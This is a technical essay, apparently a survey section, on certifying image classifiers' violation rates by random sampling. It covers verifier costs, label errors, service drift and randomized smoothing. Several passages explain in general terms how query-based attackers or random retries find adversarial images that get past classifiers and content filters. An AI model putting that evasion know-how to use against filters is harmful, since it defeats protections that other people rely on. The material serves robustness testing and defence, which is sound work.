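Wang and Tsiotras tested whether networks give the same label with at least 95% probability under Gaussian noise, allowing two minutes per problem. On fully connected networks for CIFAR-10, with up to ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, the better of the two versions of their verifier solved every problem. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, were harder. The success rate fell to 33% on the largest one for CIFAR-10, which had only four hidden layers of 32 channels.

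Calculating the branch probabilities exactly was slow, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated them by random sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all problems. The reported results therefore have some chance of being wrong. If direct sampling finds no violations in 180 draws, the violation rate is at most 5% with 99.99% confidence, regardless of the network's size.

The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does avoid an error budget. It cuts the input space into boxes, using random samples only to help decide where to cut. It then uses the network's weights to prove that some boxes contain no violations and others contain only violations. For Gaussian noise, a standard formula gives the probability of each box. The total probability of the boxes containing only violations is a lower bound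 on the violation rate, and one minus the total probability of the violation-free boxes is an upper bound.

The benchmarks for this method include ACAS Xu, aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, and a controller for a rocket lander. Dividing up the input space works best when there are few inputs. In Wang and Tsiotras's tests, an earlier method of this type solved 92% of the ACAS Xu problems, compared with 48% for BaB-prob. On CIFAR-100 images, which have 3,072 inputs, the earlier method solved 7%, compared with up to 57% for BaB-prob. All of these networks have far fewer inputs than a classifier for photographs with 150,528 pixel values, so sampling is still the practical way to bound a violation rate for large image classifiers.

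### What a verdict costs per picture

The table gives the range of average sample counts in these experiments and the corresponding cost at $0.001 per query, with one query per sample. Because the properties, confidence levels and margins differ, the table shows orders of magnitude and does not rank the tools.

| Threshold | Tool | Draws per picture | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | PRoA | 2,420 to 9,950 | $2 to $10 |
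| 0.1%, plus a margin of 0.1% | PROVERO | about 164,000 | $164 |
| 0.1% | ProCerDCL | 12,400 to 37,800 | $12 to $38 |
| 0.01% | ProCerDCL | 128,800 to 2 million | $129 to $2,000 |

Checking a threshold of 0.1% is therefore practical for a modest number of images, but checking 0.01% is practical only if the true violation rate is far below that.

The share of inconclusive verdicts depends mostly on how many pictures have violation rates near the threshold. It was 2.3% in the 840 compiler checks and 2.8% in PRoA's test on 500 pictures. Li and colleagues also checked ResNet-18 with a threshold of 0.01%, counting a disagreement only if the original network kept its label. The tool accepted 12 of 50 pictures, rejected 24 and was inconclusive on 14 (28%).

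Simulations with known violation rates show the same pattern. Near the threshold, 88% to 100% of ProCerDCL's runs were inconclusive. ProCerDCL accepted in every run with a rate of at most half the threshold and rejected in every run with a rate of at least twice the threshold plus margin. A tester who expects a violation rate of 0.05% should therefore set the threshold at 0.1% or higher, if the application can tolerate a violation rate that high.

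Raising the confidence level also added relatively few draws in Li and colleagues' noise searches on ResNet-18. Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence took 1.4 times as many draws, while halving the threshold took 1.8 times as many and halving the margin took 2.8 times as many. At ProCerDCL's rates, certifying 100 photographs at 0.1% would cost between $1,240 and $3,780.

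## What the samples must represent: images, labels and an unchanged service

A delivery firm can use a bound on the violation rate to judge how often a classifier will fail on the photographs its cameras take next year only if the test inputs resemble those photographs, the oracle detects errors, and the service doesn't change after the test. A certificate for one photograph and one kind of noise doesn't give that failure rate.

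### One classifier, two violation rates

A tester can draw a random rotation by choosing the angle uniformly or by choosing uniformly from VeriVis's list of distinct rotated pictures. Rotating the picture of 3 × 3 pixels through a quarter turn produces five distinct pictures, each with a 20% chance of being drawn from the list. But the third picture appears at every angle from 30 to 60 degrees, a third of the range, while the second appears only between 24.3 and 30 degrees, about 6% of the range. A classifier that fails only on the third picture therefore has a violation rate of 33% if angles are drawn uniformly and 20% if pictures are. If it fails only on the second, the rates are about 6% and 20%.

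The difference remains in a full-sized photograph. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the outermost pixels are about 112 pixels from the centre, so the picture must be rotated by about a quarter of a degree before they move into the next row or column. Any smaller rotation returns the original file. If the tester draws angles uniformly between −2 and 2 degrees, about 13% of the queries use the unaltered photograph, which cannot be a violation, although it is only one of the 95,496 entries in the list.

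Drawing angles from the list is convenient because a complete check uses the same list, but it doesn't represent any real camera. Drawing angles uniformly assumes that a camera is equally likely to have any tilt up to 2 degrees. To estimate the violation rate in use, the tester has to measure how the fleet's cameras are mounted and draw angles from that distribution.

### From one photograph to a population

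For a global claim, the tester must also sample photographs. The cheapest plan is to draw 2,995 photographs at random from the population and rotate each one once by a random angle. If no label changes, the violation rate averaged over the population is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The queries cost $3 at the 2017 price.

The plan needs 2,995 separate photographs. Rotating 30 photographs a hundred times each gives a similar number of queries but much weaker evidence. Suppose the classifier fails on the same 1% of photographs at every angle except zero. A sample of 30 photographs has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of containing none of that 1%, and in that case further rotations of the same 30 cannot reveal the failures.

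The average also does not show how the violations are spread across photographs. An average of 0.1% could mean that every photograph fails at 0.1% of angles, or that one photograph in a thousand fails at every angle. The tester can distinguish these cases by certifying photographs one at a time and counting how many pass.

If the test for each photograph allows an error probability δ of 1%, testing 1,000 photographs can produce about ten wrong certificates on average when all the violation rates are just above the threshold. Dividing δ by 1,000 gives 99% confidence that every certificate is right. For a threshold of 0.1%, this raises the number of clean draws needed per photograph from 4,603 to 11,508. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a million certificates would need 18,412 draws each at the same overall confidence.

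The tester must divide the budget if the buyer relies on each certificate, for example because the photographs show the 1,000 signs along a fixed bus route, but not to make a claim about the population. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen photographs all pass with 4,603 clean draws each. A photograph with a violation rate above 0.1% fails this test at least 99% of the time, so if more than about 0.3% of the population had such a rate, at least one failure would have appeared with 95% probability. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of photographs have a violation rate above 0.1%. The queries cost about $4,600.

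Mu and Lim use a similar correction for wrong verdicts on individual pictures. If a share w of pictures passes and each verdict is wrong with probability at most α, they calculate that the true share is at least (w − α)/(1 + α). Their derivation has a sign error, and the denominator should be 1 − α. With w = 90% and α = 1%, their formula gives 88.1% instead of 89.9%, so the error makes the bound more conservative.

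### Sampling images and searching around each one

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, sample photographs but replace the random alterations with a search. For each sampled image, a *local robustness oracle* returns a distance ρ′, which is how far the image must change before its label changes. The classifier also outputs a confidence κ′, the probability it assigns to its chosen label. The method bounds how often an image with confidence at least κ has a distance below ρ. Restricting the claim to confident predictions avoids the impossible requirement that no label change anywhere.

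Each image becomes a point with two coordinates, distance and confidence. For any ρ and κ, the violations are the points in the region where distance is below ρ and confidence is at least κ. If the tester fixes ρ and κ in advance, this is the ordinary binomial problem. Blohm and colleagues want a guarantee for every choice at once, so that the tester can pick ρ and κ after seeing the results. This requires the sample to be an *ε-net*, which means that it contains at least one point from every such region whose probability is ε or more.

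To see how large the sample must be, imagine a second sample of the same size s. If the first sample misses a region of probability ε, the second should contain about εs points from it, and very probably at least half that many. But both samples come from the same distribution, so the points could just as well have fallen in either. The chance that εs/2 or more points all fall in the second sample is at most 2 to the power −εs/2. Two numbers define each region, so the regions can divide the 2s points in at most about (2s)² ways. Adding up the chances of error over all these divisions gives, apart from a negligible term,

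s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) · (ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(2s)).

The number of pixels does not appear because the argument uses only the two coordinates. The number of labels and the size of the network do not appear either.

With ε = 0.01% and half of a 1% error budget for this step, the formula requires 989,534 images. A binomial test for a single pair of ρ and κ would need 52,981. A tester who listed 1,000 pairs in advance and divided the budget among them would need about 122,000, roughly an eighth of what choosing freely afterwards requires.

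The final guarantee is also weaker than ε suggests. A bound on the share of all images that are both confident and fragile says little if almost no image is confident. The method therefore uses the other half of the budget to show that at least a share p_min of images reaches the chosen confidence, and divides by it:

Pr[distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ] < ε / p_min.

With p_min = 1%, the bound is 1%. For a confidence level that half of all images reach, it would be about 0.02%.

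The sampling argument treats the classifier as a black box, but both oracles in the experiments use the network's internals. PGD is an attack that uses the network's gradients to look for a nearby violation. It can miss a closer one and so overstate the distance to the nearest violation. The other oracle, auto_LiRPA, uses the weights to prove a safe distance, which may be shorter than the true one. Because these proofs are slower, Blohm and colleagues used only 31,635 images with auto_LiRPA, which gives a bound of 5%.

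Blohm and colleagues ran 230 trials on 40 networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million weights, and compared each guarantee with results on 10,000 unseen test pictures. The results agreed with the guarantee in 211 trials and disagreed in 19. With a 1% error budget, two or three failures would be expected. The researchers point out that five of the failures came from a single split of the data, and that their estimates from the test pictures also contain errors.

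The way they sampled may also explain this. For CIFAR-10, the 989,534 images were noisy copies of 10,000 pictures, about 99 of each. The draws were independent, but they came from a distribution centred on those 10,000 pictures, and the guarantee applies to that distribution.

VeriVis could serve as an oracle without access to the weights. If a tester chose 59 photographs at random and a complete check of each one found no label change within 2 degrees of rotation, the tester could state with 95% confidence that at most 5% of photographs in the population have any violation in that range. This would cost about $5,600. However, a single violation would end the test, and every system that Pei and colleagues checked in 2017 had violations.

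### When the mix of inputs changes

Reliability engineers use an *operational profile* to describe how people use a system. It lists the kinds of input the system receives and how often each occurs. For the delivery fleet, the profile might list photographs by weather, time of day and type of road. A test sample that follows the profile represents use as long as the profile remains accurate.

If the profile changes, the old bound can still limit the damage. The *total variation distance* Λ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. The set of violations is one such set, so

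violation rate in use ≤ violation rate in the test + Λ.

Blohm and colleagues prove a version for their own guarantee, whose bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ), where Λ is the distance. With their settings for PGD, a distance of 0.1% raises the bound from 1% to about 12%, and a distance of 1% leaves no bound at all. The distance is also very hard to measure for photographs.

Knowing how the profile changed gives a tighter bound. Suppose night photographs make up 2% of the test sample but 20% of the photographs in use, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance is 18%, so a bound of 0.1% from the test becomes 18.1% in use. But no photograph is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test, so the violation rate in use is at most ten times the test bound, or 1%.

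The tester can avoid even this loss by testing day and night separately. If the tester splits a 5% error budget equally between them, 3,688 clean draws from each bound both rates at 0.1%. The overall rate is then at most 0.1% for any mixture of day and night. This takes 7,376 queries instead of 2,995 and still does not cover a change within a category, such as new street lamps.

Such changes call for monitoring. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) summarises a network's internal activity on its training data in a small probabilistic model. A monitor based on this model checks for individual inputs that hardly ever occurred in training and for a lasting shift in the overall inputs. The monitor needs the network's neuron values, so the provider of a vision service could run it but a customer could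 not. The customer can still track the brightness, blur and tilt of the uploaded photographs. An alarm shows that the inputs have changed but not whether the classifier now fails more often, so the tester still has to draw a new sample.

### When the tester cannot choose the photographs

The customer may have only a folder of photographs that the cameras happened to take. In 2004 and 2005, researchers disagreed about what a tester can conclude from such a fixed collection. Sen and colleagues built a tool called VeStA for this situation. It compared the observed rate with the threshold and reported its answer with a p-value, the probability of evidence at least this favourable to the answer if the answer is false.

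Younes accepted the aim but objected to several steps, starting with the rule for choosing an answer. If an event is required to have a probability of at least 1% and it occurs in 5 of 501 runs, the observed rate is slightly below 1%, so VeStA's rule rejects the requirement, with a p-value of 0.614. Accepting it would have had a p-value of 0.562, so the data support acceptance slightly better. Younes's own rule is always to choose the answer with the lower p-value.

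Younes's more serious complaint was that Sen and colleagues treated a p-value as a limit on the test's error rate when they handled nested probability requirements. The difference is large for a classifier. If 500 photographs produce no violations and the threshold is 0.1%, both rules accept with a p-value of about 0.61. A classifier with a violation rate just above the threshold would pass this test about 61% of the time. Younes conceded that his own rule gives no useful limit on the error rate either.

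He also noted that Sen and colleagues had chosen their sample sizes by hand after earlier trials, although their results gave the impression that the tool adjusted the sample automatically. A p-value obtained by trying different sample sizes is open to the same objection as optional stopping. Sen and colleagues had stated that VeStA could not guarantee a limit on its errors and that its p-value depended on the particular sample.

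Younes was right about error rates, but a fixed collection can still give a sound bound if the customer fixes the error budget and lets the data determine the threshold. With 2,000 photographs, an error budget of 5% and no violations, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.15%, which is sound because the results did not influence the number of photographs. The customer cannot also require a threshold of 0.1%, since that would take 995 more photographs.

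Both sides needed the collection to be representative, and Younes made this assumption explicit. He also pointed out that VeStA reused parts of a run as if they were fresh samples, which is valid only if the system's future depends on its present state alone. Treating consecutive video frames as independent samples raises a similar problem. The customer can avoid it by picking photographs at random from the whole year's uploads, provided the firm keeps every upload, including the blurred ones.

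### What the oracle counts as an error

An oracle that only compares labels misses errors that are the same at every angle, as in the balloon example. If rotation never changed MobileNet's labels, this oracle would report no violations, while an oracle with the correct labels would report 29.3%, the network's ordinary error rate in Pei and colleagues' tests. The label-comparing oracle also counts a violation when a rotation corrects a wrong label.

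The two can work together. If a rotated photograph gets a wrong label, then either the original already had a wrong label or the label changed. Therefore

error rate after rotation ≤ error rate before rotation + rate of label changes.

A tester who bounds the first term at 2% and the second at 0.1% has a bound of 2.1% on their sum, and needs correct labels only for the unrotated photographs. The tester has to split the allowed probability of error between the two tests.

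Correct labels are hard to get, even for the best-known test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used trained networks to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

| Test set | Pictures | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of all pictures |
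|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These shares are minimums, because nobody checked the pictures that the networks did not flag. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators checked the whole ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. A third of the pictures had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) gives similar figures for 625 of the classes, with several labels on roughly 40% of pictures and no valid label on about 5%.

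Wrong labels limit how small a violation rate a tester can measure. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the measured violation rate can differ from the true one by up to e in either direction. A perfect classifier would disagree with ImageNet's original labels on about one in every eight pictures. Even on MNIST, which has the smallest share of wrong labels of these sets, a perfect classifier would have only about a 1% chance of showing no apparent violations in 2,995 random pictures.

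Wrong labels can also hide a classifier's errors, which is more dangerous for a buyer than counting correct answers as errors. If the classifier has learned the same mistakes as the people who labelled the test set, the oracle counts those mistakes as successes. Northcutt and colleagues found that large networks such as NASNet reproduce ImageNet's wrong labels more often than smaller ones such as ResNet-18. If 0.15% of the labels are wrong, a measured bound of 0.1% only supports a true bound of 0.25%.

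The tester has to recheck the label of every picture in the sample, including those on which the classifier and the label agree. Rechecking only the disagreements removes false alarms but misses the pictures that the classifier and the label get wrong in the same way. Rechecking the whole sample is feasible because the bound needs correct labels only for its 2,995 pictures, not for all 50,000.

Rechecking labels becomes more important as classifiers improve, because label errors then account for a larger share of the remaining failures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimated that at least 36% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that classifiers tend to get wrong.

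Careful annotators also make mistakes and change their minds about the task. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every visible object, but dropped this rule because the result depended on how hard each person looked. In a case study, the annotators reviewed difficult pictures where GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, had disagreed with them, and they accepted the model's answer about half the time. A tester therefore needs to write down what counts as a correct label before the test. Otherwise, someone can turn violations into successes by redefining the classes after seeing the results.

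### Whether the service stays the same

The binomial formula assumes that the unknown violation rate is the same for every query. In a commercial service, that rate can change whenever the provider replaces the model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, sent standard test sets to services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others at intervals between 2020 and 2022. Performance had shifted in more than 60% of the 63 pairs of service and test set.

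On COCO, a set of over 120,000 everyday photographs, the accuracy of the image tagging service EPixel fell by more than 20 percentage points between October 2020 and February 2022, and over 70% of its answers changed. The accuracy of Microsoft's tagging service rose by about 10 points on the same photographs. Google's fell by 1 point on one set and rose by 3.7 on another.

A service can change even if its accuracy does not. After an update, Microsoft's emotion recognition gave different answers for about 3% of the pictures in one set of faces, but its accuracy hardly changed because new errors replaced old ones. That is thirty times a violation threshold of 0.1%, so a certificate at that threshold could not be relied on after such an update.

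A customer can check for updates by regularly resending the same pictures. If an update changes 3% of answers, a random set of 99 pictures contains at least one changed answer with 95% probability, and each check costs about 10 cents at the 2017 price. Detecting a change in 0.1% of answers takes 2,995 pictures, as many as a new certificate requires. The customer may reuse these pictures for the new certificate only if the provider did not use them to train or select the new model.

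Regular re-testing also requires larger samples, because the allowed 5% chance of error is divided among the tests. For 95% confidence that twelve monthly certificates are all correct, each test needs 5,478 clean draws instead of 2,995.

An update in the middle of a test is harder to notice. If the service is updated halfway through 2,995 clean draws, only the second half is evidence about the current model, and it supports a bound of about 0.2%. The full sample does bound the average violation rate of the two versions, but only the current version will classify future photographs.

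Random answers are less of a problem than updates to the service. A multimodal language model that classifies images may choose the words of its answer partly at random, so the same file can get different labels. If the randomness in each answer is independent of the others, the number of violations still follows a binomial distribution, and the violation rate includes the model's randomness.

The measured violation rate depends on what the oracle compares. Suppose the model answers "stop sign" 99.9% of the time and "balloon" otherwise, whatever the angle. If the oracle compares each answer with the correct label, the violation rate is 0.1%. If it queries the model again on both the original and the rotated picture for each sample, it compares two random answers, which disagree about 0.2% of the time.

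Even a fixed model's output for a picture can depend on the other pictures in the queue, because graphics processors handle pictures in batches and the software may use a different calculation for a different batch size. Li and colleagues checked this for ProCerDCL on about 100,000 noisy pictures. Repeating a batch, shuffling it or replacing half of it never changed a label comparison. Running each picture alone instead of in batches of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 results for one network and 1 of 25,600 for another, both compiled with TensorRT.

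Four changes in 25,088 is a rate of 0.016%, which hardly matters at a threshold of 0.1% but exceeds a threshold of 0.01%. Li and colleagues therefore treat each certified rate as valid only for the batch size used in the test. A customer of a shared service cannot control the batch size, since the provider may group requests from many customers.

In practice, a certificate should be dated and should specify the model version, image preprocessing, batch size, oracle and input distribution it covers. It lapses if any of those five conditions changes. This works if the provider lets customers stay on a fixed version and announces when it will be replaced. Otherwise, customers have to rely on repeated checks, and an update can go unnoticed until the next one.

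## Why a low violation rate does not exclude an adversarial input

A bound of 0.1% on the violation rate over the 95,496 distinct rotations of a photograph still allows up to 95 violations. If there is only one, the 2,995 random draws used to establish the bound have a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance of finding it, a tester who never repeats a picture has to try 90,722 rotations, which is 95% of them.

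A low enough violation rate does rule out violations in a finite list. If a list of 95,496 pictures has a rate below 1 in 95,496, none of them is a violation. Establishing that rate with independent draws takes about 286,000 queries, three times as many as checking every picture once.

Someone who wants a violation has an easier task than the tester, because one is enough. If 95 of the rotations are bad, trying rotations at random finds one after about 1,000 queries on average, which cost $1 at the 2017 price. A bound on the violation rate limits random search, which takes at least 1,000 queries on average if the rate is at most 0.1%, and at least a million if it is at most one in a million. It does not limit a search that uses the classifier's earlier answers to choose the next query.

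In a continuous space, violations can exist but have probability zero, in which case no random sample will ever contain one. Digital images are discrete, but the difference hardly matters. When every pixel value may change by up to one level, the chance of drawing one particular violating image is 1 in a number with almost 72,000 digits.

### Random noise in 150,528 dimensions

A linear classifier shows how close to a photograph a violation can be even when random noise almost never produces one. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two labels by whether the total exceeds a cut-off. The boundary between the labels is a flat surface in the space of all pictures. Let r be the Euclidean distance from the photograph to the nearest point on the boundary.

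The shortest way to change the label is to move straight towards the boundary. Noise of length ε in a random direction moves the picture mostly sideways. In d dimensions, its movement towards the boundary is close to a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation ε/√d, so the violation rate is

p ≈ Pr[Z > r√d / ε],

where Z is a standard normal variable. The rate is 0.1% when r√d/ε is 3.09. For a picture with 150,528 values, √d is 388, which gives

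ε = (388 / 3.09) r ≈ 126 r.

The noise can therefore be 126 times as long as the distance to the nearest violation before the rate reaches 0.1%.

Suppose all the weights have the same size, and changing every value by one brightness level in the right direction is just enough to change the label. All 150,528 changes then push the total the same way. In random noise, about half the changes push the total up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. If pixel values could go below 0 and above 255, the noise would have to change them by about 126 levels on average, half the full range, to flip the label in 0.1% of copies. A person would not notice a change of one level, but would struggle to recognise a picture under that much noise.

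The table gives the ratio ε/r for three sizes of picture and three violation rates.

| Picture | Values | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 24 | 18 | 9 |
| 224 × 224 pixels, colour | 150,528 | 167 | 126 | 65 |

Requiring a much lower violation rate closes little of the gap. Lowering the bound from 0.1% to one in a billion makes the test a million times stricter but only halves the ratio. To bring the ratio down to 2 for the largest picture, the tester would have to show that the violation rate has more than 9,000 zeros after the decimal point.

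The growth with √d is a known result. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) clearly distinguishes robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial changes. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the √d ratio from linear classifiers to more general ones. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives similar bounds for several kinds of noise and shows that they accurately predict how deep image classifiers respond to such noise.

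Drawing noise "of length up to ε" also rarely tests small changes. In 150,528 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.0005% of its radius, so almost every draw has nearly the maximum length. A classifier that mislabelled every picture within half the radius could still pass, because a random draw lands there with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸. A certificate for one noise size therefore does not apply to smaller sizes. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, the violations lie between distances 1 and 2, so the violation rate is 50% when the noise has a range of 2 but 5% when it has a range of 20.

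### Searching with the same number of queries

Suppose the linear classifier is a service that returns its exact total along with the label. An attacker can alter one pixel value at a time and measure how much the total changes. After 150,529 queries, one for the original image and one for each value, the attacker knows every weight and can compute the nearest violation exactly. At the 2017 price, these queries cost about $151.

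An attacker can still find a nearby violation with fewer queries. With 2,995 queries, the attacker can measure how the total changes along 2,994 random directions and combine them into the direction that reaches the boundary soonest, at about √(150,528/2,994) ≈ 7 times the distance r. A tester might use the same number of queries on random noise 100 times as long as r. The violation rate at that length is about 0.005%, so the tester has an 86% chance of seeing no violations and certifying a violation rate of at most 0.1%. That certificate is correct, even though the attacker has found a violation at a fourteenth of the certified noise length.

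Neural networks are not linear, and services may round their scores or return only labels, so a real attacker has to repeat the measurements as the image changes. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues (2018) and Guo and colleagues (2019) showed that Google's vision service was vulnerable to such attacks, which need only queries. A provider can make these searches slower and more expensive by limiting queries, but this does not remove any violations. An attacker may also search on a similar network and send the service only the finished image.

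### Do sampled distances track attack distances?

If pictures that withstand more random noise also withstand stronger attacks, a tester could use sampling as an easy substitute for an attack. Baluta and colleagues tested this idea with a measure they call *adversarial hardness*, the largest noise size at which PROVERO still returns "Yes" for a threshold of 0.1%. They compared it with the smallest change each of two attacks, PGD and C&W, needed to alter the label. Both attacks use the network's weights.

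Across the 38 networks, with 25 pictures each, the correlation between hardness and attack distance averaged 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for C&W. For the five ImageNet networks alone, the averages were 0.72 and 0.65. Baluta and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for every network, but this cannot be right for the lowest correlation, 0.39, which has a p-value of about 0.06 with 25 pictures.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with a different attack, a threshold of 1% and about 100 pictures per task. They tested each network after compiling it with TorchInductor and with TensorRT. The correlation was positive in 46 of the 48 combinations of task and compiler but averaged only about 0.55. It varied widely, as the table shows.

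| Network | Pictures | TorchInductor | TensorRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| DeiT-Small | ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The two studies' results differ most for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where Baluta and colleagues had found correlations of 0.79 and 0.69. Image size alone does not explain the low correlations, because DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, has a high correlation on ImageNet, and MobileNetV2 has almost none on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

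The near-zero correlations for the ResNets may partly reflect a poor measurement of attack distance. Li and colleagues first used an existing attack on all the networks, but on the vision transformers it returned nearly the same distance for every picture, which left little variation to correlate with. When they wrote a better attack for the transformers, the agreement in ranking rose in all ten combinations, by 0.27 on average. The ResNet results still come from the original attack. The comparison also leaves out every picture on which the attack failed.

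A sampled distance can correlate perfectly with the distance to the nearest violation and still not be a safe distance. For a linear classifier, the noise length at a violation rate of 0.1% is always 126 times the distance to the nearest violation, so the correlation is exactly 1, yet every certified ball contains violations. Correlation supports using sampled distances to rank pictures or networks by robustness. To get a safe distance, the tester would also need to know the ratio of the sampled distance to the nearest-violation distance, which varies across networks and kinds of change.

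Li and colleagues' certified noise sizes were several times the attack distances. In a test on networks with weights rounded to eight bits, each extra unit of attack distance came with 3.8 to 6.5 extra units of certified noise. For a linear classifier at a violation rate of 1%, the ratio of certified noise to attack distance would be 12 for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10-sized images. The measured figures may be lower because a real network has several boundaries around an image, any of which noise can cross, or because the attack missed the nearest violation. The comparison of noise size with attack distance is rough in any case, because the main attack kept pixel values within the original image's range and the noise did not.

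The gap between the certified size and the attack distance disappeared when Li and colleagues allowed only nine pixels in the corner of an MNIST picture to change. The certified size was then about 0.9 times the attack distance for the median picture, as expected with so few dimensions. It was smaller than the attack distance on more than half of the pictures. Nearly all of these searches ended at a noise size where the violation rate was already close to the threshold, so random noise had often produced violations closer than the closest one the attack found.

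### When nobody is searching

Rain, dust and a loose camera mount are not aimed in the direction that harms the classifier most. The many dimensions that make violations hard for a tester to find also make them unlikely to occur by accident. In the linear example, random noise 100 times as long as the distance to the nearest violation changes the label in only about 1 of 19,000 noisy copies. If such noise is the only disturbance a camera meets, the violation rate gives the failure rate directly, and the nearest violation hardly matters in practice.

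Baluta and colleagues argue that the distance to the nearest violation is very hard to measure, because an attack gives only an upper limit and a better attack may lower it. A violation rate does not depend on which attacks are known. They also caution that adversarial hardness is a different quantity from the distance to the nearest violation.

Searching for an adversarial input takes neither malice nor skill, which weakens this defence. Suppose a website uses a classifier to block certain photographs, and 0.1% of slightly altered copies of a blocked photograph get through. A user who crops and brightens the photograph at random and uploads it again has a 1% chance of success within ten attempts and a 63% chance within a thousand. Software that adjusts pictures until the service gives a favourable label does the same faster. The website can limit the number of attempts, which protects it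 against blind retries but much less against someone who has prepared the picture elsewhere.

Whether a bound on the violation rate is enough depends on who supplies the images and whether they benefit from an error. The rate is a reasonable basis for judging a fruit-sorting machine, a program that labels an archive of old photographs, or how often a tilted camera causes a wrong label in a delivery fleet. It is a poor basis for judging content filters, face-recognition locks and identity-document checks, where some users benefit from a wrong answer. For a road-sign classifier, the bound can cover tilted cameras and dirty signs, but not a sticker designed to fool the classifier.

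### Randomized smoothing: from a rate to a guarantee

Randomized smoothing turns a sampled rate into a claim of no violations, but it requires replacing the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which takes a vote among noisy copies of the picture. Formally, g(x) is the most probable label of f(x + noise), where the noise on each pixel value is an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the top label to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same label to every picture within the distance

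R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The proof asks how much harm an attacker can do by moving the picture. A change of length s moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by s, and some of the copies then land where f gives a different label. For a given p, the top label loses the most copies if f is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the move. That boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and after the move the top label's probability is

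Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumptions about the network and works with black-box access.

To estimate p, Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label. They then count how many of 100,000 fresh copies get that label and compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, they put it into the formula for R.

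If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 99.993%, and R is 3.81σ. The table gives the result for other counts. The last column shows by how many brightness levels an attacker could change a single pixel value if all the others stayed the same, for σ = 0.25 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Copies that agree | Lower bound on p | Guaranteed distance R | Change to one value |
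|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ | 243 levels |
| 99,000 | 98.9% | 2.29σ | 146 levels |
| 90,000 | 89.7% | 1.26σ | 81 levels |
| 60,000 | 59.5% | 0.24σ | 15 levels |

Even if 1% of the noisy copies get a different label, the smoothed classifier has no violations within 2.29σ, with 99.9% confidence.

The √d gap remains. With σ = 0.25, the noise changes each value by about 64 levels. The largest distance in the table, 0.95, is only about 0.6 of a level per value if an attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values. The noise is about 100 times as long as the change it protects against. More samples help little, since a million agreeing copies would raise R only from 3.81σ to 4.35σ.

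The guarantee also covers only small Euclidean distances. If neighbouring pixels differ by ten levels on average, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes it by a Euclidean distance of about 16R. A smoothed classifier with this certificate could therefore mislabel a slightly shifted stop sign.

### The guarantee belongs to the smoothed classifier

The original classifier f may have a violation right next to the photograph. The theorem rules out such a violation only for g, so a customer who certifies g and then sends single queries to f has no protection. Using g requires sending many noisy copies of every photograph, in ordinary use as well as during the test. With 100 copies, one answer costs 10 cents at the 2017 price.

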